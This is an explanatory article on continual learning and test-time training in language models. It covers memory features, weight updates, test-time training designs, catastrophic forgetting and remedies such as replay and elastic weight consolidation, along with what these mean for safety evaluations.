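# Continual learning and test-time training in language models: how updates work, how to interpret them and how to verify that they stay safe

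## What does it mean for a language model to keep learning after release?

Continual learning is lasting change to a deployed AI system in response to what it encounters in use. It is still uncommon in language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers normally finish training a model before they release it, and the model then stays the same until they release another version, whatever users tell it. Companies and researchers have begun to build systems that keep changing after release. Some of the changes are as modest as a text file of notes that the assistant reads at the start of each conversation, while others modify part of the network itself. A related technique, test-time training, changes part of the network while it processes a single input and usually discards the change afterwards.

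Continual learning and test-time training matter for safety because testers examine most models before release. If a model changes later, the test results are for an earlier version, and someone has to work out how far they still hold.

### How a model learns

Suppose a software team uses a coding assistant on its private codebase, none of which appeared in the assistant's training data. The team has its own conventions, such as looking up customer accounts with an in-house function called `load_ledger`, where public code would more likely use a name like `get_account`.

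The assistant's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large model has billions of them. The weights store the assistant's general knowledge of Python but nothing about `load_ledger`.

*Activations* are the intermediate numbers the network computes while it processes an input. They change with each file the assistant reads, while the weights stay the same.

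The *context window* is the text the model can take into account at one time: the request, the conversation so far and any files the software has added. The window holds a limited number of *tokens*, the words or fragments of words in which models read text. If someone pastes in the file that defines `load_ledger`, the assistant can use the function straight away, with no change to its weights.

*Loss* is a number that measures how badly the model predicted. For pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, give it as

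$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $P$ is the probability the model gave the token $w_t$ after reading the tokens before it. Suppose, for simplicity, that `load_ledger` is one token, and that the assistant gives it a probability of 1% where it comes next in the team's code. That token adds about 4.6 to the sum, compared with about 0.7 if the probability were 50%.

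A *gradient step* is one small correction to the weights. For each weight, software calculates which direction of change would lower the loss and how steeply, then moves the weight a little in that direction. In symbols, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A step on the team's code makes `load_ledger` slightly more likely by changing weights that the assistant also uses for everything else.

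*Fine-tuning* is a further round of gradient steps on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an instruction with a good response. The team might use its old bug reports, each paired with the code that fixed the bug.

An *adapter* is a small set of added weights that a developer trains while the original ones stay fixed. In LoRA, the low-rank kind, the product of two thin matrices is added to one large weight matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has about 65,000. The team could keep its adapter in a separate file and remove it to get the original assistant back.

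*Reinforcement learning from feedback* works from scores instead of model answers. The model produces an output, a score called the reward comes back, and gradient steps make high-scoring outputs more likely. In September 2025 Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gave a simple case from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. They wanted Tab, the editor's autocomplete model, to show a suggestion only when the programmer was at least 25% likely to accept it. So let an accepted suggestion earn 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

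$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward keeps quiet below the threshold, though nobody has told it the threshold. (The reward Cursor actually uses is more complicated, and takes account of the length of the suggestion, among other things.)

Developers also use reinforcement learning before release to make chat models helpful and to make them decline harmful requests. In one common version, as Chen and colleagues explain, a second network learns from records of human preferences and then scores the model's responses. The learned tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of Python.

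### What the freeze guarantees

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), the freeze is easy to overlook, but safety evaluations depend heavily on it. Because the weights are frozen, users get the same model that the evaluators tested. If a government institute finds that a model gives no useful help with malware, that finding stays current until the developer releases a new version, which the institute can then test. A saved copy of the weights at one moment is called a *checkpoint*, and each release of a frozen model is a single checkpoint.

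Freezing the model also makes it the same for everyone. Answers still vary because each word is picked partly at random, but the same input gives the same probabilities for every user on every day. Testers can therefore treat a sample of conversations in the laboratory as a sample of conversations anywhere.

This guarantee covers only the weights, so a company may still change the instructions and tools around them. It also depends on the company leaving the weights unchanged between announced versions, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that outsiders have little information about how often updates happen. Freezing the weights doesn't improve a poor evaluation, though it does mean that the evaluation applies to the model people are using.

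There are obvious reasons to keep updating a model's weights after release. A coding assistant whose training ended in January has no training data on a library released in March. It will also repeat a mistake that the team using it has corrected a hundred times. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an alternative, an assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. By the sixth month, its weights differ from those of the first month and from those the evaluators tested.

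### Four levels of learning

That assistant is an extreme case, and many systems fall between it and a frozen model. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) sorts systems by what changes. It calls one exchange with the system a *turn*, and the exchanges that share a context window a *session*.

| Level | What changes | How long it lasts | The coding assistant |
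|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No time at all | The team explains `load_ledger` with every request |
| In-context | The contents of the context window | Until the session ends | One explanation serves for the afternoon |
| Storage-based | An external store that the system can write to and read from | Across sessions, until someone or something edits the store | A line in a notes file tells tomorrow's session to use `load_ledger` |
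| Parameter-based | The system's own parameters, chiefly its weights | Across sessions, until later training overwrites the change or an operator restores an old checkpoint | `load_ledger` becomes the likely prediction, with no note anywhere |

Formally, after turn $t$ of session $s$ the system is in a state $z_{s,t}$, which includes its weights, stored memories and the conversation so far. Its reply to an input $x$ is drawn from the distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. In a frozen system the state stays at its starting value $z_{0,0}$, so the distribution depends only on the input. At every other level the state can change, so the same question can have different answers on different days. For this reason Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study how a system's behaviour changes over many sessions, as well as how it behaves at the start.

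Real systems combine levels, and some features belong to more than one. For example, an assistant may look up documents in a searchable index, and Pacchiardi and colleagues count changes to the index itself as partly parameter-based. They exclude one-off fine-tuning started by a user and new versions from the developer. Both can change every weight, but someone decides to make each of these changes, whereas the systems Pacchiardi and colleagues consider adapt to experience on their own.

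Which of these methods count as continual learning is partly a matter of taste. A simple and now fairly common definition is that a continual learner undergoes persistent updates during deployment, where an *update* is the difference between a model's weights, or its stored memory, before and after a learning step. Storage-based and parameter-based systems both meet this definition. In-context learning mostly doesn't, because closing the session returns the system to its starting state, although a session that ran for months would be hard to exclude on principle. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses a much narrower definition that counts only changes to the weights, arguing that a model with a memory feature is merely looking things up. Its reason for the narrower definition is practical, since an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows a reliable way to remove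 a harmful pattern from the weights.

That difference is real, but it seems a better reason to distinguish two kinds of continual learning than to say that only one of them counts. A note with an instruction to skip security checks will do harm in every session that loads it, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

Test-time training doesn't fit neatly into any of the levels because it changes weights, as parameter-based learning does, but the change usually lasts no longer than the contents of a context window.

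### Bounded, legible, shared

Two systems at the same level can carry very different risks. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay from a 2026 series on learning agents, distinguishes them in three ways.

Updates are *bounded* if they must keep the model within a set distance of the checkpoint that was tested, and *unbounded* if they can move it arbitrarily far away. This definition doesn't specify how to measure distance, and the choice matters because a small change in weights can cause a large change in behaviour.

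Updates may be *legible* or *opaque*. A person can open the coding assistant's notes file and read that it now prefers `load_ledger`. If the same preference were stored in the weights, it would be a slight shift in a great many numbers. Text tends to be legible and weights tend to be opaque, with exceptions. Researchers may find ways to interpret some changes to weights, and a memory store can hold strings of numbers that mean nothing to a reader.

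Updates may also be *individual* or *shared*. A bad habit the assistant picks up from one programmer affects only that programmer if it is kept in their own notes, but it affects everyone if all copies use one memory or one set of weights. The essay's early example of sharing is several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, working on one task with the same instruction file.

All three are matters of degree. The essay's main concern is updates that are both unbounded and opaque, and sharing makes the problem worse, because nobody could tell what the system had learned or remove it once the system had drifted too far. The essay's stated hope is that companies will not publicly release agents with unbounded updates.

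### What products do in late 2026

According to Lawfare, no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use as of early 2026. The laboratories' documentation from later that year describes products that learn by storing information.

ChatGPT has kept notes since April 2024, when OpenAI let users ask it to remember particular facts. A year later, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and builds up a memory without being asked. The system in OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, uses a stronger version of this process. It also revises old entries, for example by changing a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore into one about a past trip. These updates change what ChatGPT has stored, and users can read and correct a summary of it. But according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may leave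 out details that ChatGPT can still draw on, and the sources shown under a reply may not include everything that shaped it.

Claude's memory is relatively easy for users to read. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves separate topics during a chat, and the user can open, edit or delete each one. Memory is on by default for individual accounts and off by default for Team and Enterprise customers. Claude does not save some information, such as government ID numbers and criminal history, even if the user asks it to.

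Coding agents can use files to retain information between sessions. Each Claude Code session starts with an empty context window, and Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two ways to carry knowledge into it. People write CLAUDE.md files, which a team can share along with its code or a company can install on every machine. The agent also writes its own notes, called auto memory, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these load at the start of every session. Only auto memory is learning by the system itself. Neither is binding, since Anthropic says that Claude treats both as context and recommends a separate mechanism for blocking an action outright. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar optional feature that turns earlier sessions into local memory files in the background. OpenAI's *Memories* advises teams to keep any rule that must always apply in a separate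 document.

An unpersonalised temporary chat in ChatGPT neither uses nor creates memories, apart from limited safety uses in rare, high-risk situations, and Claude's incognito chats add nothing to its memory. In both, the model still adapts to the text in its context window, but the next session starts without that text. Conversations can also affect a model's weights, though more slowly, because OpenAI may use personal chats to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off.

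Cursor does change its models' weights, and quickly. In September 2025 it needed one and a half to two hours to release a new Tab checkpoint to users and collect the data for the next training step. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor was doing something similar with Composer, its larger coding model, and could ship a new version as often as every five hours. These updates are opaque. They are also shared, because programmers' reactions are used to train a common model instead of a personal one.

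Whether this counts as parameter-based continual learning is debatable. Cursor's staff designed the loop, and it runs each Composer checkpoint through a set of tests before release, so one could call the result a rapid series of new versions. On that view, Composer is still frozen after each release, but only for about five hours. If an outside evaluator needed a week to test one checkpoint, Cursor might have released thirty newer ones by the time the report was finished.

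## How does test-time training change a model's weights while it reads?

Test-time training updates a model's weights within a single input, often with a gradient step every thousand tokens or so, whereas Cursor's updates take hours and reach every user. Most research on test-time training in language models aims either to handle very long inputs efficiently or to solve an unfamiliar kind of problem by first training on a few examples of it.

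### Memory as a small network

In a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, tokens influence one another through *attention*. For each token, the network computes three vectors, called a key, a value and a query, and stores the key and value in a list. To process a new token, it compares that token's query with every key in the list and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query well. When the coding assistant reaches a line that needs a customer account, the earlier line that called `load_ledger` might be a good match. The list keeps every key and value, so it grows with each token, and each new token takes a little more computation than the last.

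Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, replaced the list with a small network inside the layer. The small network's weights, called *fast weights*, change as the model reads, while all the other weights, called *slow weights*, stay fixed. The number of fast weights doesn't depend on the length of the text, so the ten-thousandth token takes no more computation than the tenth, but the layer has to compress what it has read.

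In the form that recent language models use, the procedure goes like this:

1. The software splits the input into chunks of, say, 1,000 tokens.
2. For each token in the first chunk, the slow weights compute a key $k$, a value $v$ and a query $q$.
3. The layer runs each query through the fast weights $W$, and the rest of the network uses the results to predict the next tokens.
4. The layer also runs each key through $W$ and measures how far the result is from the matching value. This is the loss. It is *self-supervised*, meaning that the targets come from the text itself and nobody has to label anything.
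5. The software takes one gradient step on $W$ to reduce the loss, added up over the chunk.
6. The next chunk goes through the same steps with the new $W$, and so on to the end of the input.
7. Before the next input, the software resets $W$ to its starting value.

Predictions within a chunk use the fast weights from the previous chunk, as *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) specifies. If the model updated on the current chunk first, a prediction could depend on the token it was supposed to predict. But this means the fast weights contain nothing about the current chunk until it ends, so most designs keep ordinary attention over the last few thousand tokens.

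In the simplest case $W$ is a single matrix. The loss for one pair, its gradient and the resulting update are

$$\ell(W)=\tfrac12\lVert Wk-v\rVert^2,\qquad \nabla_W\ell=(Wk-v)\,k^\top,\qquad W\leftarrow W+\eta\,(v-Wk)\,k^\top$$

The term $v-Wk$ is the error, the part of the value that $W$ doesn't yet return for this key. Multiplying it by $k^\top$ turns it into a matrix that corrects the output for that key, and for any other key in proportion to how much the two overlap. (Sun and colleagues leave out the ½, which only doubles the gradient.)

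### Two keys in one matrix

Let $W$ start at zero and let the step size $\eta$ be 1. The first pair is $k_1=(1,0)$ and $v_1=(1,0)$. The matrix returns $(0,0)$ for this key, so the error is the whole of $v_1$, and the update gives

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Now $W_1k_1=(1,0)$, so one step has stored the pair perfectly.

The second pair is $k_2=(0.6,0.8)$ and $v_2=(0,1)$. Before the step, $W_1$ returns $(0.6,0)$ for this key, because the key partly overlaps with the first one. The error is therefore $(-0.6,1)$, and the update gives

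$$W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-0.36&-0.48\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The second key now returns $(0,1)$, as it should. But learning the second pair has made the first key return $(0.64,0.6)$ instead of $(1,0)$.

The size of the damage is the second error multiplied by the overlap between the keys, $k_1\cdot k_2=0.6$. If the second key had been $(0,1)$, the overlap would have been zero and the first pair would have stayed intact. Real keys have many more than two dimensions, which makes it easier to keep their overlap small. But a 100-dimensional space can hold at most 100 directions that have no overlap with one another, and a long document has far more tokens than that.

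The matrix is large enough for both pairs, in fact. A different choice,

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\\0&1.25\end{pmatrix}$$

returns both values exactly. The second step missed it because that step considered only the newest pair, and the remedies for interference in the next section mostly work by making later steps take account of earlier learning.

Chunk size also affects recall. If both pairs arrive in the same chunk, the software computes both gradients at the starting point, $W=0$, and adds them. The first key then returns $(1,0.6)$ and the second returns $(0.6,1)$, so neither is right. Updating after every token avoids this, but each step must wait for the one before, which wastes hardware built to run thousands of operations in parallel. As a compromise, *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) proposes computing all the gradients from the weights at the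 start of the chunk while still updating the fast weights token by token.

### Training a model to learn well

In the example, the keys and values were given. In a real model, the slow weights produce them, and a badly chosen key would make the fast weights store something useless. The developer therefore trains the slow weights so that learning while reading improves the model's predictions.

This makes two loops, one inside the other. The *inner loop* is the procedure above, in which the fast weights change as the model reads, both during training and after release. The *outer loop* runs only before release. The developer has the model read a training text with the inner loop switched on, measures how well it predicts each next token, and takes a gradient step on the slow weights to improve those predictions. Because the predictions depend on the inner loop's gradient steps, the outer loop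 has to compute gradients of gradients. In the version by Sun and colleagues, the outer loop learns how to compute keys, values and queries, the starting value of $W$, and the inner loop's step size for each token.

*Dynamic evaluation*, the predecessor of test-time training in language models, had only the inner loop. A language model trained in the usual way continues to train on the test text as it reads. Mikolov and colleagues pioneered this method, and Krause and colleagues extended it. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) tested what the outer loop adds. They removed attention from a small Transformer, so that it had no memory of anything before the current token, and then updated its weights by gradient descent as it read. These updates helped only slightly after ordinary training. When the outer loop had prepared the starting weights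 for them, the model predicted almost as well as one with full attention.

### Designs for long inputs

Sun and colleagues compared two kinds of fast weights, a single matrix and a two-layer network, with Mamba, an efficient architecture that also compresses the text into a fixed-size memory. Mamba's predictions stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens of context, while the test-time training layers still improved at 32,000. In an ablation (an experiment that changes one component at a time) on their smallest model, shrinking the chunks from 2,048 tokens to 16, with one step per chunk, lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest gain of any component. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

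Processing such small chunks is very slow on modern chips. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) found in *Test-Time Training Done Right* that earlier methods often used less than 5% of a graphics processor's computing capacity. Their large-chunk method, LaCT, updates the fast weights only once every 2,048 tokens or more. This raised usage to as much as 70% and let the fast weights grow to 40% of the model. LaCT also uses a simpler loss, $-v\cdot f_W(k)$, where $f_W$ is the small network. If $W$ were a single matrix, each step would add $vk^\top$ to $W$, regardless of what $W$ already returned for that key.

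Large chunks alone gave worse language modelling than token-by-token methods. With a larger nonlinear memory and a better optimiser, LaCT outperformed two strong efficient architectures at predicting later tokens and retrieving facts from the text. The same method worked in a 14-billion-parameter video model. It is less clear how much the fast weights contribute to the language results, since LaCT also uses attention over a recent window. *Modular TTT* (2026) includes a comparison in a similar setting, with a window and chunks of 512 tokens. Switching off the fast weights improved the 160-million-parameter model and made almost no difference to the 930-million-parameter model.

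In Tandon and colleagues' own method, TTT-E2E, the inner loop uses the ordinary loss for predicting the next token and no longer uses keys and values. The model in effect does a little more pre-training on whatever it is reading. An assistant using TTT-E2E would become slightly more likely to predict `load_ledger` after each chunk of the team's files. The fast weights are in the *MLP layers*, which sit between a Transformer's attention layers and process each token separately. TTT-E2E updates the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network and puts a second, fixed MLP layer beside each one to protect what the model learned before release.

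At 3 billion parameters and on texts of 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E predicted the next token better than a Transformer with full attention and processed the text 2.7 times as fast. Its advantage in prediction came mostly from the earlier tokens. Tandon and colleagues suggest that this is because a model with fixed weights has to be good at everything that might come later, while TTT-E2E only has to be good at the present chunk, since its weights will have changed by the next one.

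TTT-E2E recalled details very badly. In a test that hides a pass-key in a long irrelevant text, full attention found the key 99% of the time at 128,000 tokens, and TTT-E2E found it 6% of the time. TTT-E2E has ordinary attention over the last 8,000 tokens, which is about 6% of the text, and a plain model with the same window and no test-time training scored 7%. The fast weights therefore seem to have contributed nothing to recall. This kind of memory is unreliable for an unusual requirement that a user mentions once, at the start of a long session. Training is also 3.4 times slower than for full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of the training.

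TTT-E2E also learns from its own output. Once it has written enough to fill a chunk, it takes a gradient step on that text before writing more. Tandon and colleagues found the resulting text reasonable in a limited check of 8,000-token continuations, but they tested only base models, which lack the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant.

All three designs require a developer to train a model for the purpose. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to add this ability to existing models. The method uses the last matrix of the existing MLP layers as the fast weights, starting from its pre-trained values. It also changes the training target, building it from the tokens that follow the current one, so that the layer stores associations it will need for prediction. If a layer learned to reproduce the current token instead, having processed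 `account = load_ledger` wouldn't help it much the next time `account =` appeared.

They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model, on the same additional data of about 35 billion tokens, one with their method and one without. On RULER, a set of long-context tasks, the method raised the score from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000. At 4,000 tokens, the score fell slightly, from 96.6% to 96.1%. Models with 8 and 14 billion parameters gained two to three points at 64,000 tokens. The gains are modest, but the comparison is fair and the method can be added to existing models.

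| Design | Fast weights | Tokens per step | Language models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues' layers | A matrix or two-layer network that replaces attention | 16 | 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters |
| LaCT, from Zhang and colleagues | A larger network that works beside windowed attention | 2,048 or 4,096 | 760 million and 3 billion |
| TTT-E2E, from Tandon and colleagues | MLP layers in the last quarter of the network | About 1,000 | 125 million to 3 billion |
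| In-Place TTT, from Feng and colleagues | The last matrix of existing MLP layers | 512 or 1,024 worked best | 500 million to 14 billion |

### Practising on the problem first

The other branch of test-time training looks much more like ordinary fine-tuning. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) applied it to ARC, a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid.

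The system makes practice problems out of each puzzle's examples. If there are three, the system hides the answer to one and uses the other two as demonstrations, then does the same for each of the others. It creates more problems by flipping or rotating the grids or swapping their colours, up to a total of 250. The system trains a new LoRA adapter on these problems, uses it to answer the real question, and starts the next puzzle from the original model.

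Practice raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on 80 puzzles from 5% to 29%. Without the flipped and recoloured copies, the model solved 16 fewer puzzles, and with one adapter shared among all the puzzles, it solved 7 fewer. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 53.0% on ARC's full public validation set, or 61.9% when combined with a method that writes programs. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) reports that a similar method took only 12 to 51 seconds per puzzle on one consumer graphics card.

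Those results are for the first version of ARC, and researchers have since moved to harder versions. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private test of ARC-AGI-2 in the December 2026 results. The best team scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

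Systems can do well on the new versions without gradient steps. The system in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without training any weights on the test games. Its agents try out actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in a set-up that let it carry forward notes it chose to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the terms of the previous section, both systems learned in context and through storage, though weight updates might have improved their results.

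Test-time reinforcement learning trains the model with a score instead of worked examples. The best-known case is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, which reached the silver-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Tandon and colleagues describe the system as prompting a language model to generate easier problems related to the target problem, then doing reinforcement learning on them before returning to the target. This works well in mathematics because a proof checker can score each attempt. Without a checker, the reward has to come from a weaker signal, such as agreement among the model's attempts. If agreement is rewarded, the gradient steps will reinforce any mistake that most of the attempts share.

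### Is this different from reading a prompt?

A model with fixed weights can also learn to use `load_ledger` from its context window, much as if someone had trained it to. Several mathematical results suggest that the resemblance is more than superficial.

One of them takes a single line of algebra. Suppose a matrix $W$ in the network receives activations $a$ for some token when there is no prompt, and $a+d$ when there is one. Then

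$$W(a+d)=\Big(W+\frac{(Wd)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\Big)a$$

So at this point in the network, including the prompt has exactly the same effect as leaving it out and adding a small update to $W$. In this sense every prompt is an implicit weight update, though I don't think the identity shows very much.

The added matrix depends on $a$, so it differs from token to token. The same construction works for any change in the input, even one from which the model learns nothing useful.

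*Linear attention* is a form of attention that takes less computation and omits the step that turns the matches into an average. For a query $q$ it returns $\sum_s v_s\,(k_s\cdot q)$, so each stored value counts in proportion to how well its key matches the query. Sun and colleagues proved that this is identical to test-time training with a single matrix that starts at zero, if all the gradients are computed at that starting point. In the two-key example above, the first key returned $(1,0.6)$ when both pairs arrived in one chunk. Linear attention gives the same answer, $1\times(1,0)+0.6\times(0,1)$. Sun and colleagues also showed that ordinary attention fits the same framework, but its learner has no weights to update, because it keeps all its examples and compares each new case with them.

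Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, extended the first result to larger inner networks. They consider any inner network whose last layer is a plain matrix $W$, with $\phi$ standing for everything before it. After the layer has read tokens 0 to $t$, its output is

$$o_t=\hat q\,W_0+\sum_{i\le t}(\hat q\cdot\hat k_i)\,g_i$$

with vectors written as rows. Here $\hat k_i$ is the key of token $i$ after it has passed through $\phi$, and $\hat q$ is the latest query after it has done the same. The term $g_i$ is the correction that step $i$ makes to the output, which for the squared loss is $\eta$ times the error. This has the form of linear attention, with $\hat k_i$ as the key and $g_i$ as the value. In the worked example, the value that the second step stores is $(-0.6,1)$, the error, and not $(0,1)$.

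The equivalence is looser when $\phi$ also changes during reading, because the "keys" and "queries" then depend on everything that came before. Liu and colleagues therefore simplified a LaCT language model step by step. Updating only the last layer of the inner network improved perplexity from 16.43 to 15.93. Reducing the model all the way to standard linear attention gave 16.80, about 0.4 worse than the original and 0.87 worse than the best version, so most of the components could be removed with only a small increase in perplexity.

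They also found evidence against the idea that the fast weights memorise pairs. When they retrained the model with the inner gradient reversed, so that each step made the loss worse, perplexity improved slightly to 16.19. They attribute this to the outer loop, which trains the rest of the network to flip the sign back if the layer stores $-v$ instead of $v$. That makes sense for LaCT's loss, where each step adds a multiple of $v$ regardless of earlier steps. It wouldn't work for the squared loss in the two-key example. Repeated reversed steps on the first pair would make the first key return $(-1,0)$, then $(-3,0)$, then $(-7,0)$, and no fixed change of sign can undo that.

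Reversing the gradient of the fast weights may also do little harm because these weights contribute little, as in the comparison in *Modular TTT*. The two experiments used different settings, so this is a guess. Liu and colleagues exclude TTT-E2E, whose inner loss comes from the end of the whole network, and their theorem doesn't cover adapters trained on practice problems.

For those methods, the evidence suggests the opposite. Akyürek and colleagues note that in-context learning doesn't always behave like a standard learning algorithm, and their results show a practical difference. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, a model with ten worked examples in its prompt scored 50.5%. After gradient steps on the same ten examples, it scored 57.8%. The model gained something from the gradient steps that it hadn't gained from reading the examples, though the steps also took more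 computation. Tandon and colleagues likewise found that TTT-E2E improved predictions slightly even when the model had full attention over its input.

How much test-time training changes a model depends on the design. A layer of fast weights that the outer loop has trained from the start is close to a form of attention that uses less compute, and calling its memory "weights" is partly a choice of terminology. Gradient steps on an adapter or on the model's own MLP layers change the model more, because they alter the computation that stores its general knowledge and habits. Whether a model still refuses harmful requests after such steps needs to be measured, and a later section covers the measurements.

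For a tester, though, the reset may matter more than the choice of weights. If the software restores the starting weights after every input, the system is as consistent across users and days as a frozen model. Testers can then examine the starting weights and the update rule as one fixed system, provided they run it with updates switched on and include inputs long enough to trigger many updates. The mathematics doesn't require the reset, and without it (step 7), the same algorithm becomes continual learning. Feng and colleagues reset at the end of each document to stop one text leaking into the next, while Tandon and colleagues mention work on a robot that improved much more without a reset.

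## How does a model keep what it learns, and why does it forget?

Unless someone resets the weights, each update starts from the result of the previous one, so the model keeps both what it has learned and any damage. *Forgetting* is the loss of an earlier ability or behaviour through later learning. Researchers usually measure it as the drop in score on an old task after the model trains on something new. They call a sudden, severe drop *catastrophic forgetting*, and have known about it in neural networks since the 1980s.

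Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained a language model on competition maths, then science questions, then tool use (choosing the right software function for a request), then coding. One of their training methods, SDPO, gave these scores on two of the tasks:

| | Competition maths | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.7% | 48.9% |
| After training on maths | 56.4% | 52.1% |
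| After further training on science, tool use and coding | 34.4% | 9.9% |

Training on maths added 24 points to the maths score, and the later training removed 22 of them. The tool-use score ended far below where it started, even though the model had trained on tool use just one stage earlier.

Learning something new sometimes improves a model's performance on old tasks, which researchers call *backward transfer*. Chen and colleagues describe a project in which further training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for Chinese also improved its results in its original language.

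### Why new learning overwrites old

A gradient step lowers the loss on the current examples, regardless of its effect on others. If an old task depends on the same weights, the model's score on it can fall, just as storing the second key in the two-key matrix spoiled the first. Training on both tasks at once avoids this, because examples of both then influence every step.

Models probably don't forget mainly because they run out of room. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, point out that a large network can perform a task equally well with many settings of its weights, so one of the settings that suit the old task probably suits the new one too. *Nested Learning* (2025) puts more emphasis on capacity and treats forgetting as a natural consequence of compressing experience into a limited network. Limited capacity may well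 matter over a model's whole lifetime, but a billion-parameter model can forget badly after learning a thousand facts, which seem far too few to fill it.

Even correct examples can cause forgetting. Suppose the software team trains its assistant on bug fixes that all come from one engineer. The gradient steps make correct fixes more likely, but they also favour that engineer's style over other correct ways to write the same fix. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves that fitting such preferences can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers, so that the model gets questions wrong that it used to get right. The proof covers only a very simple model that outputs a single token. In that model, reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness avoids the problem if the gradients are exact and the model starts out favouring no style.

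### Replay and penalties

The most direct remedy is *replay*, which means continuing to train on some of the old data:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}$ is the loss on the old examples and $\lambda$ sets how much they count. Chen and colleagues conclude from six studies that mixing in 5–15% older data consistently preserves general abilities during continued pre-training on a new language or subject.

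*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses replay in a simplified setting, where the model is a mixture of an old behaviour and a new one. If ordinary fine-tuning uses only new data, the best solution gives the old behaviour no weight. If 10% of the data is old, the old behaviour keeps a 10% share. Real models tend to retain much more than this because their output depends on the prompt, which the simplified model lacks. A real model can write Python for one prompt and Chinese for another, so producing more of one when asked doesn't require producing less of the other.

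Replay requires old data, which a developer may not have or may not be allowed to keep. For example, a company that fine-tunes an open model rarely has the model's original training data. One solution is to have the model write its own training examples. Another is to use similar public text. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) does this and adds a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. With a light penalty, models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters learned the new task as well as with standard LoRA fine-tuning and forgot less than a seventh as much on average. A penalty ten times as strong almost eliminated forgetting but slowed the new learning a little.

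*Elastic weight consolidation*, the method of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, penalises changes to the weights themselves and needs no old examples during the new training. After the network has learned task A, the software estimates how much A depends on each weight. While the network learns task B, it then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_B+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big[F_1(\theta_1-a_1)^2+F_2(\theta_2-a_2)^2+\dots\big]$$

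where $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the loss on B alone, $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, and $a_i$ is the value it had after task A. The sum runs over all the weights. The importance $F_i$ comes from the Fisher information matrix. Near a minimum, it equals the curvature of the loss on A, so it shows how quickly A suffers when the weight moves. The penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the important weights.

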